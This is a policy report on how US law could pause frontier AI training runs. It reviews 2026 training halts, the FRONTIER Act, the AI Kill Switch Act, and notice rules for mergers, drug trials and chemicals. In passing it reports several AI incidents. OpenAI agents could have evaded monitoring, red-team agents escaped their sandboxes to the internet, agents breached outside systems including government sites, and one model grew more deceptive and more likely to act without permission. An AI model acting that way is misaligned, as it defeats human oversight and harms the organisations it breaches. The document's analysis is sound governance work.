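By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described required safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, and the people judging the case may also want the model finished. An outside review has already found problems the company had missed. The research groups METR and Redwood Research reported in October that OpenAI's agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The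 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. On 16 November, it signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose first work is meant to complement its safety cases. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will put a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will get access to selected training checkpoints and data, and will check claims about matters such as whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

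This is much better evidence than a compute estimate. But four months is longer than a typical frontier run, so Apollo might reach its conclusions about a run only after the run has finished.

### What made companies stop in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the company's first major training halt on 18 August. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers another halt the next month.

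| What OpenAI halted | What prompted the halt | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | Two weeks |
| Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | The need for stricter safety and security in the training environment | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model in training got limited internet access through a configuration error | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |

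The August halts were partial. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then cleared each type of work separately.

One of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that applies only when a company is about to release a model would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, also applies mainly to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases.

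The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run. The model responsible may not have come from that run, but the company had restarted it on the basis that its new requirements were in place. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. So the safeguards still had serious weaknesses after weeks of improvements, and an official reviewing the restart in August could easily have approved it too.

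OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, the company's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission. Earlier that month, OpenAI had called the predecessor its most aligned model yet. A developer therefore can't assume that further training will preserve good behaviour, or use one model's test results as a safety case for the next.

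Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. InfoCom reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any safety incident. The delay is therefore weak evidence about danger, but it is the closest case to a waiting period. It was nearly as long as the 49 days that a 60-day notice would have added to the run planned for 1 May in the earlier example.

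### Who decided, and when officials heard

The companies present these halts as their own decisions. OpenAI's August post does not name the person who ordered the pause. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports, citing employees, that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Anthropic once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that promise in February 2026, Axios reported.

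OpenAI now leaves the first decision to staff on call. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

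Stopping the machines is even quicker. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a central control that stops research work from generating more model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Reinforcement learning can't continue without that output, but pretraining can, so OpenAI would presumably stop a pretraining run by other means.

Much less is publicly known about when governments found out. The White House official who confirmed OpenAI's message about delaying Astra's release did not say when the message arrived. In its posts of 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI does not mention telling a government about the pauses in training.

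Some officials may have learned of incidents because their own systems were affected. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Frenkel and colleagues report that OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach several organisations' systems, including the websites of US government agencies. California's 15-day reporting rule would also have applied to any incident that met its definition of a critical safety incident.

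### What an earlier notice would have added

The halts at OpenAI show that a company can stop reinforcement learning and start it again, though OpenAI says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. The events that prompted the halts happened after training had begun, but someone may still have been able to object earlier.

There were grounds for concern about OpenAI's safeguards before anyone knew what its models would do in the Hugging Face incident. Months earlier, two employees emailed senior executives to warn that the newest models were not being monitored properly during testing. According to Frenkel and colleagues, who saw the messages, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all other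 work in which models used tools. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI also conceded that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

The EU's notice would not have exposed this weakness, because it has to contain little more than a compute estimate. The 2023 US order was better on this point because it covered the physical and digital security around training. BIS could also have asked about monitoring in its follow-up questions.

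*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) proposes a fuller notice that would include the expected dates and compute, a description of the training data, a forecast of the model's level of capability, and the company's plan for monitoring risks during the run. An official who had seen that plan could have asked OpenAI which uses of tools its monitoring didn't cover. The answer would have given the official a good reason to ask for wider monitoring before the work continued, which is easier to justify than cancelling the run.

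That would have required an expert to read the plan and know what to ask, and the notice would have had to cover evaluations as well as training. The confidential channel for employees that Chaudhry recommended to BIS might have helped more, because two people inside the company had already found the problem.

No notice could have listed the configuration error behind the September incident, because OpenAI did not know about it. But officials could have asked the company to attack its own environment before restarting the large run in August. That might have exposed the error before the model found it. It might also have delayed the restart by less than two weeks, since OpenAI finished its later tests and repairs within the 11-day pause.

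## Who could order a run to stop?

As of December 2026, no American law expressly lets an official halt a training run. An official who had spotted the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face incident could have asked the company to close it, but could not have ordered the company to stop work until it had done so. The federal government forced a finished model off the market in June 2026, using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes. Two bills from July 2026 would create clearer powers.

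### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) says that Commerce prohibited the company from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model.

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Anthropic presumably had no way to check every user's nationality, so in practice it had to withdraw the model from everyone. It also suspended access to a second model, Mythos. The restrictions ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began.

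The government was worried about hacking. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos had unusually strong cyber capabilities, and Fable 5 belongs to the same class of models. Bullock says a particular vulnerability prompted the June decision, and that whether the decision was wise depends on whose account of the vulnerability's seriousness one believes. His main complaint is about the process. The government seemed to him caught by surprise, and it improvised with legally doubtful powers that were not designed for AI, without giving the company due process.

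The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that after June other companies could not treat the government's requests as voluntary. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

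This is good evidence that the government controlled the timing of one release without a statute authorising it to. It is weaker evidence of a licensing system, since a licence normally has published conditions and a way to appeal. The centre worries most about the absence of both. It points out that the Defense Department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and that a president could use the same informal control to favour a company he had invested in. It also accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

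The centre says the June restrictions starkly contradict the licensing clause in the president's own order. That is a fair political criticism, but the clause did not change Commerce's powers under export law.

### Could existing powers reach a training run?

Fable 5 was on sale, so a ban on foreign users eliminated Anthropic's whole market for the model. The same order served during a training run would mainly affect the company's own staff, because an unfinished model has no users.

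If Commerce controlled the technology used in the run, the company might need a licence before some of its foreign engineers could work on it, though citizens and permanent residents could continue. The licence requirement might slow a company that relied heavily on engineers with temporary visas, but it would not require anyone to switch off the cluster. Export controls would affect a company training in a data centre abroad more, because it would have to send the model out of the United States. They are therefore a poor tool for stopping a domestic run, and officials would still have to find out about the run first.

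Emergency economic powers have a similar limit. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's 2023 order relied on this law for its rules on foreign customers of American cloud services. The law would be much harder to use against an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas. The president could cite foreign investors or the risk that a foreign power would steal the model, but a court might well find the foreign connection too weak.

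The DPA offers an indirect route by letting the president require companies to put defence work first and allocate facilities to it. He could in principle claim a cluster for government computing and displace the run using it, but he would need a real defence use for the machines. An order to leave them idle would supply nothing to the armed forces, so Mehra's argument that the Act exists to secure supplies is much stronger against such an order than it was against a survey. The power also lapses on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it again.

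### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The FRONTIER Act would create an express power to halt a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they published in June. Bullock's list of the draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk includes audits and incident reports but no power to halt a model, so the sponsors seem to have added one within weeks of the Fable episode.

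Under section 8 of the House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary would have to find that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of these:

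- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- the model evading the control of its developer or user

"Imminent" is a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be close even if the harm is not. Commerce could argue that a model able to escape its developer's control creates a present risk, even if no attack is likely for months. A developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a court would have to decide which reading is right.

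The order could cover only part of the work or particular people, or apply only while certain safeguards are missing. For example, Commerce could forbid a company to train a model with tools that reach the internet until the company's monitoring covered those tools. That would have suited OpenAI's problem in summer 2026 much better than a complete halt.

### How long an order would last

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination of the risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate to allow it. A final order would need a written finding that states its factual basis.

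| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order takes effect | When the developer receives it |
| Developer applies for a hearing | Within 10 days |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | Within 30 days of the application |
| Provisional order lapses | After 45 days, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| Final order lapses | After 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it on a new finding |

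Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 5 March. The Secretary has until 4 April to decide. If he takes that long, the provisional order lapses on 11 April unless he has issued a final order by then. A final order issued on 11 April would last until 10 July. Together, the two orders would stop the developer for 131 days, longer than a typical frontier training run, before the Secretary had to justify a renewal.

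At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order and give the developer all the information used to justify it. The Secretary would also have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions stated in it, and answer any request to lift it within 14 days.

Until a final order followed, a developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington would then review the final order and could set it aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. For a short run, the provisional order therefore matters most, and a judge would not normally consider it in time to affect the run.

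The bill does more to protect developers from other parts of government. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. A developer could sue to block an action that bypassed it. This would make the June restrictions harder to repeat, though Commerce could still cite a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from foreign governments.

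A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The fine alone might not persuade it to stop, because leaving a one-gigawatt cluster idle would waste $20 million a day, according to the estimate used earlier for a waiting period. But the Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

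### Could an order reach an unfinished model?

The power covers "development", but only of a frontier model, which the bill defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading of that definition, Commerce could not restrict a model until its training had passed that total. The 2023 order had the same problem with its interim threshold.

The literal reading protects runs just above the threshold almost to the end, but the largest runs for only a short time. If each run took 90 days at a steady pace, one of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would pass the threshold on day 75, one the size of Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26) on day 26, and one of 10^27 on day 9.

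Commerce could argue for a broader reading. The bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, which suggests that a model can qualify during training. But this wording also fits the literal reading, because it would cover a company whose unfinished run has already passed 10^26 operations. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether a model can qualify before that point.

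A developer could also argue that a half-trained checkpoint is not a frontier model, because the bill requires a frontier model to be "made available or used" in commerce and nobody outside the company is using the checkpoint. It could further argue that "development" does not cover training, because the bill leaves the word undefined and elsewhere lists "development" and "training" as separate activities. The June draft had defined development to include training. Neither argument is very convincing, because courts usually read "commerce" broadly and the ordinary meaning of developing a model includes training it. The past tense in "was trained" is a more serious obstacle.

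Post-training is easier to cover than pretraining. The compute total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a model that passed 10^26 operations in pretraining would be covered from the first day of post-training. The reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI halted in August would probably have been covered, if their base models were large enough.

An order can also cover a model's successors. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it applies to any version the developer makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original. It also applies to a new model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs. The bill's wording here is "any model", so the new one would not have to pass 10^26 operations itself. If Commerce had restricted one model and the company used it to write training data for the next, the order could cover the new run from the start. It would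 bind the company, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and helped them, but not an unrelated party that trained a model on the same outputs.

So an order could probably apply to a very large run partway through, and to post-training from the beginning, but it is unclear whether it could prevent a first pretraining run from starting. Congress could fix this by copying California's SB 53, which also counts the computing power a developer intends to use.

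### Anthropic's draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill in October 2026. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes a narrower power than the one in section 8. The government could block a model's release or use only over a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The same figures of 50 people and $1 billion would apply.

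Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. This protects against abuse better than the FRONTIER Act does, because a judge would look at the evidence before the company had to stop, but it would probably be slower in an emergency. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, as the company that Commerce restricted in June.

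Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far did not cause widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. That shows how high the threshold is, but the test concerns future risk, so officials would not have to wait for a disaster of that size. The more important limit for training runs is that the power described in the summary covers release and use. A company might be using a model internally while still training it, but it is not clear that a judge could stop the training itself.

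The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would act later still. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The Secretary would first have to determine that a serious incident "has occurred". Such incidents include:

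- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

These conditions are easier to meet than a risk of 50 deaths, and some involve no physical harm. But the incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The company must also already offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

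The Hugging Face incident might therefore fall outside the bill, although the sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu could reply that a test stops being a test once the agents are inside another company's computers. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports him, because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", and the unreleased model would still be a problem for his argument.

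The compute requirement is close to the FRONTIER Act's. That Act would cover systems developed with computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Performing 10^26 operations would take an H100 running at 40 per cent of top speed about 69 million hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

The bill lists three actions: stopping a system's output, cutting off its users, or shutting it down. Stopping output would also interrupt reinforcement learning on the same model, but not the pretraining of a new one. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, twice the basic civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act. Homeland Security would also have to inspect the site or examine the company's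 records to verify that it had complied. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains no comparable check.

The two bills would conflict as written. The FRONTIER Act would bar any other official from restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless the law giving that power refers expressly to section 8, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not do. Homeland Security could say that it was responding to a past incident rather than an imminent risk, but the two often occur together, and a company ordered to shut down could readily argue in court that the FRONTIER Act barred the order.

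### Prospects after the November elections

Neither bill has become law. Both will expire when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, unless the current Congress passes them first. If they expire, their sponsors could reintroduce them.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is not enough to legislate alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and President Trump can veto what Congress passes. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

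The FRONTIER Act has been delayed. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic supporter of the bill, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add containment rules after the Hugging Face incident. By late November, Trahan was still rewriting it, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without him.

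Trahan published an outline of the new version on 19 November, but the full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The changes reported so far concern state laws, incident reports, and disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. It is unclear from these reports whether section 8 will stay the same.

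Obernolte is also trying to pass a bill before the new Congress begins. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, describes it as the summer's AI bill, with $100 million a year for a federal centre on AI standards. That description fits Bullock's account of the June draft better than it fits the FRONTIER Act, which contains no such funding. If Obernolte is advancing the June draft, the bill may not include a power to halt training.

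Lieu is also pressing for a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November, so he will have more influence over the agenda next year. But in late November his bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

The Senate has several separate proposals but no agreed text. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the main ones. Mark Warner wants a process led by NIST to test and verify models. Maria Cantwell's framework would require developers to report incidents promptly, including failed safeguards and dangerous cyber capabilities. Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. These proposals would produce information or lawsuits, but none, as the firm describes them, would give an official an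 emergency power to stop a run. Bernie Sanders has proposed a general pause, which belongs with the bills that would require permission before training.

### Notice in one law, power in another

American governments have so far asked for notice without the power to act on it, or proposed the power without asking for notice.

| Measure | Does the government hear of a planned run? | What could it order? |
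|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and BIS proposal | Yes | Nothing about the run itself |
| EU AI Act | Yes, though sometimes after the run starts | Risk measures and market restrictions, with no express power to halt training |
| Export controls of June 2026 | No | Limits on foreign access |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No | A temporary halt to development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Baker Botts mentions no such duty | A court-ordered halt to release or use |
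| AI Kill Switch Act | No | Shutdown of a commercial system after an incident |

The EU comes closest to combining advance notice with the power to stop a run. GPT-5.6 is a partial exception in the United States, because OpenAI told officials about its plans and then held back at their request. But that arrangement was informal and concerned the model's release, after training was over.

The FRONTIER Act would make the division harder to fix because, as introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about a model's training when the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. That ban would almost certainly cover a state law requiring notice of large runs. Trahan's outline would let states keep stricter rules.

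Supporters of an emergency power can argue that it doesn't need advance notice. Few companies train frontier models, and their largest clusters are public knowledge. The incidents that alarmed people in 2026 came from models that could already act, not from pretraining alone. Once a model can act, reports from companies, auditors and employees can alert the government. A developer loses little by pausing at a checkpoint, so officials can wait for real evidence, and dozens of harmless runs can go ahead without paperwork.

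This argument is strong for post-training and internal use, where an order could take effect within hours of an incident, but much weaker for the start of a run. The Secretary has to describe the acts or circumstances that create the risk, and section 8 gives him no power to demand documents about a run that worries him. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed auditors for much of that information. They would have wide access to the largest developers and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but they would normally report only every six months. Those developers would not have to hire an auditor until at least a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable one, while section 8 has no such delay.

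An emergency test also does not cover smaller problems. It would have been hard to call the gap in OpenAI's monitoring an imminent risk of 50 deaths, so the Secretary would have had no grounds for an order, and without a notice, nothing would have prompted him to ask about the gap. The Secretary might also never use the power. Section 8 leaves the decision to him alone, and Bullock observes that the present Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has shown little sympathy for concerns about AI safety.

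The FRONTIER Act already contains most of what a notice requirement would need. A large developer may not develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at Commerce, and it must renew the statement by the date of any material change. The statement identifies the company and its offices, owners and contacts, but not its training runs. If Congress added planned runs to the statement, with expected dates and compute, a company would have to update it whenever its plans changed materially. Congress would also have to raise the penalty for developing a model without a current statement, because the proposed $10,000 a day comes to only $900,000 over a 90-day run.

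## How do other fields turn a notice into a chance to object?

Companies in several American industries already have to notify an agency and then wait, giving it time to object. Three examples are the rules for mergers, human trials of new drugs, and new chemicals. In each, much depends on what happens if the agency hasn't responded when the waiting period ends.

### Mergers

Before 1976, American companies could complete a merger before antitrust officials had examined it properly. Even if the government later proved in court that the merger was illegal, judges often could not undo it. In 1976, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act made companies report large deals in advance and wait. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department run the system together, and the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* explains how it works.

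Whether companies must file notice of a deal depends mainly on its value. The minimum was $126.4 million from February 2025, and the FTC adjusts it every year. The buyer and seller usually both file information about the deal, their businesses and the industry. They then wait, usually for 30 days, and may close the deal if officials do nothing.

Officials who need more time must send a "Second Request" for more information and documents before the 30 days end. The companies cannot close the deal until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed, so the delay depends partly on how quickly they respond. To block the deal after that, the agency normally has to persuade a court that the deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

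Companies reported 2,006 deals in the year to September 2025. Officials could have sent Second Requests for 1,944 of them, but did so for only 41, or 2.1 per cent. They took action against 18 deals, including two that companies had not reported under the Act. Only five of these actions began with a contested lawsuit. In the other 13 cases, the companies settled, restructured the deal or gave it up.

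The FTC can change a deal even if it loses in court. It failed to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but its lawsuit had already led the companies to sell part of a competing business.

### Drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application takes effect after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold (Pink Sheet, *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*, 2018), so the trial can begin even if the agency never responds.

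The FDA does not need a court to impose a hold. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the head of a review division typically makes the order, and can do it by telephone. The grounds for holding a Phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of human testing, include:

- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury
- investigators who lack the right training and experience
- a misleading or incomplete brochure about the drug
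- too little information to assess the risks

Because of the last ground, the FDA can put a trial on hold without showing that the drug is dangerous. For example, it can do so if the company's animal studies do not support the dose the company wants to give people. The FDA does not use this power to redesign every study, and it says in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it will defer to companies on the design of Phase 1 trials.

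When the FDA puts a trial on hold, the company can no longer treat the agency's silence as permission to proceed. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to review the answers, but the trial cannot go ahead until the FDA says so. The FDA can also hold a trial that is already under way. No new patients may then join, and those taking part are expected to come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

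Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to resolve a problem before ordering a hold. According to older FDA guidance, discussion settles most potential holds. Pink Sheet counted 360 full holds in fiscal year 2017, each stopping every trial under an application. The figure is old, and it does not give a refusal rate without the number of applications.

### New chemicals

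Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that is not on the national inventory. Until 2016, the EPA could drop a notice without reaching a conclusion, and the company could then sell the chemical. This happened in about 80 per cent of cases, according to the EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Congress then changed the law so that the EPA must make a finding on every notice before the company can go ahead.

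The EPA can allow a chemical without restrictions if it is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If the chemical may present such a risk, or if there is too little information to tell, the EPA can restrict its use or demand tests before anyone sells it. Between June 2016 and July 2025, the agency completed 2,299 cases:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
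| Allowed with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 473 | 21% |
| Not allowed, or not allowed until the company supplies more information | 23 | 1% |

A federal appeals court later cancelled nine of those 23 orders.

The EPA refuses few chemicals, but it is very slow. It can extend its 90-day review period to 180 days. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that the EPA typically decided within 90 days less than 10 per cent of the time. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 453 chemicals under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 had waited more than 90 days, and 307 of those had waited more than a year. The EPA is not responsible for all of this delay, since about a third of its open cases in July 2025 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

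The EPA says the 2016 change increased its workload about fivefold. A former head of its chemical safety office told a Senate committee that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). Before 2016, an overworked EPA let chemicals through without a finding, but now its delays keep them off the market, so the notice works much like a licence application.

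An industry witness at the same hearing said unclear terms in the law, such as "may present unreasonable risk", had led the EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals. The EPA's yearly figures suggest that the wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. Of the notices on which it made a finding, the agency allowed 77 per cent without restrictions in 2019 and 19 per cent in 2023 under the same legal test, although the chemicals may have differed.

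### The three regimes compared

| | Mergers | Drug trials | New chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A deal above a set value | A plan to test a new drug on people | A plan to make or import a chemical not on the inventory |
| What the company files | Details of the deal, the businesses and the industry | Trial plan, investigators, and evidence on the drug's quality and safety | Details of the chemical, including planned production volume |
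| First wait | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| If the agency is silent | The deal may close | The trial may begin | The chemical stays off the market |
| How the wait gets longer | Second Request, then 30 days after the companies comply | Clinical hold, then up to 30 days to review the company's answer | Up to 90 more days by law, often far longer in practice |
| What the agency must show to stop it | A likely loss of competition, normally to a court | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge | Possible unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge |

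### Applying the terms to a training run

A rule could require developers to file 30 days before starting a large run, let them start if officials said nothing, and make them wait longer if officials asked for data. This would be lighter than the 60-day notice considered earlier. A run decided on 20 April and planned for 1 May would start on 20 May, 19 days late instead of 49.

The cost of a request for data would depend on whether it restarts the waiting period or only pauses it. Say a developer files on 1 March to start on 31 March. On 21 March, officials ask how it will monitor the model, and the developer answers on 11 April. If officials then get a new 30 days, as in a merger review, the run can start on 11 May, 41 days late. If they get only the ten days that were left, it can start on 21 April, 21 days late. An idle one-gigawatt cluster costs about $20 million a day, so the delay would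 cost about $820 million in the first case and $420 million in the second.

The developer could avoid either loss by filing 71 days before its planned start. Officials could also release routine runs early. American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026) notes that the merger agencies ended the wait early for 265 deals in fiscal year 2025, after resuming a practice they had suspended for four years.

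Officials would also need grounds for stopping the run. The merger test works because the agencies enforce a familiar standard and can show a judge evidence about actual companies and markets. No equivalent standard exists for the danger of a model that does not exist yet. The FDA's power to act on missing information would suit AI training better, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Officials could have used a similar power to act on the gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

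Officials could also use the same power to stop every run, since nobody can reliably forecast dangerous abilities before training. Congress could prevent this by listing what a filing must contain, such as the compute estimate, the dates, how the weights will be secured, the monitoring plan and the results of the developer's attempts to break its own containment. Officials could hold a run if one of these was missing or clearly inadequate, but not just because the finished model's abilities were unpredictable.

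There are good reasons to put the list in the statute. The FTC and the Justice Department introduced a longer merger form in February 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. While the government appeals, the agencies are accepting the older form, which they consider inadequate. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that an agency normally needs clearance before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions, and that getting it can take up to 208 days. That is longer than two typical frontier runs combined. Questions written for one developer about one run should avoid this delay.

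If a company changes its plans during a review, for example by revising its planned production volume, the EPA may have to redo the risk assessment. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2025, almost a quarter of the risk assessments it completed in the programme were reworks. The flexible notice described earlier would lead to fewer of them.

Pausing a training run is also easier than undoing a merger. Merged companies are hard to separate, so merger review depends almost entirely on the wait before the deal closes. Because a developer can resume a paused run, officials could accept a short first wait if they kept the power to hold the run later, as the FDA does with clinical trials. But a hold would not remove abilities the model had already learned or recover a stolen checkpoint.

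### Does it help that there are so few runs?

Salvador (2024) argues in *Certified Safe* that a compute threshold would leave officials with only a small number of models to review, so they could review them thoroughly and quickly. If each of the 15 companies in BIS's highest estimate started two frontier runs a year, officials would receive 30 filings and could give each one its own team. By comparison, the EPA received 192 full notices and more than 200 applications for exemptions in fiscal year 2024, and could not keep up. Salvador accepts that better algorithms could bring many more models within reach of the threshold and overwhelm the regulator.

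But an agency with few filings also learns slowly. At 30 filings a year, it would take about 67 years to receive as many as the merger agencies did in fiscal year 2025. The EPA received 40,151 premanufacture notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*, so it could compare a new chemical with many earlier ones. A new AI regulator would have almost no earlier filings for comparison, and the models would change from year to year.

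If one run in 50 ought to be stopped and officials see ten runs a year, there is about a 36 per cent chance (0.98^50) that they will see no such run in five years. They could spend those years approving everything without learning whether they would recognise a bad case. If one merger in 50 also ought to be stopped, the merger agencies would see about 39 bad deals every year.

This would also make a refusal harder to defend. Mark and Scher note that a regulator's criteria must not be arbitrary, and that the regulator must support them with evidence and apply them consistently. An agency that had refused only one run would have little evidence to show a court. Salvador doubts that anyone can yet write a complete list of requirements for a safe model, because the risks are new.

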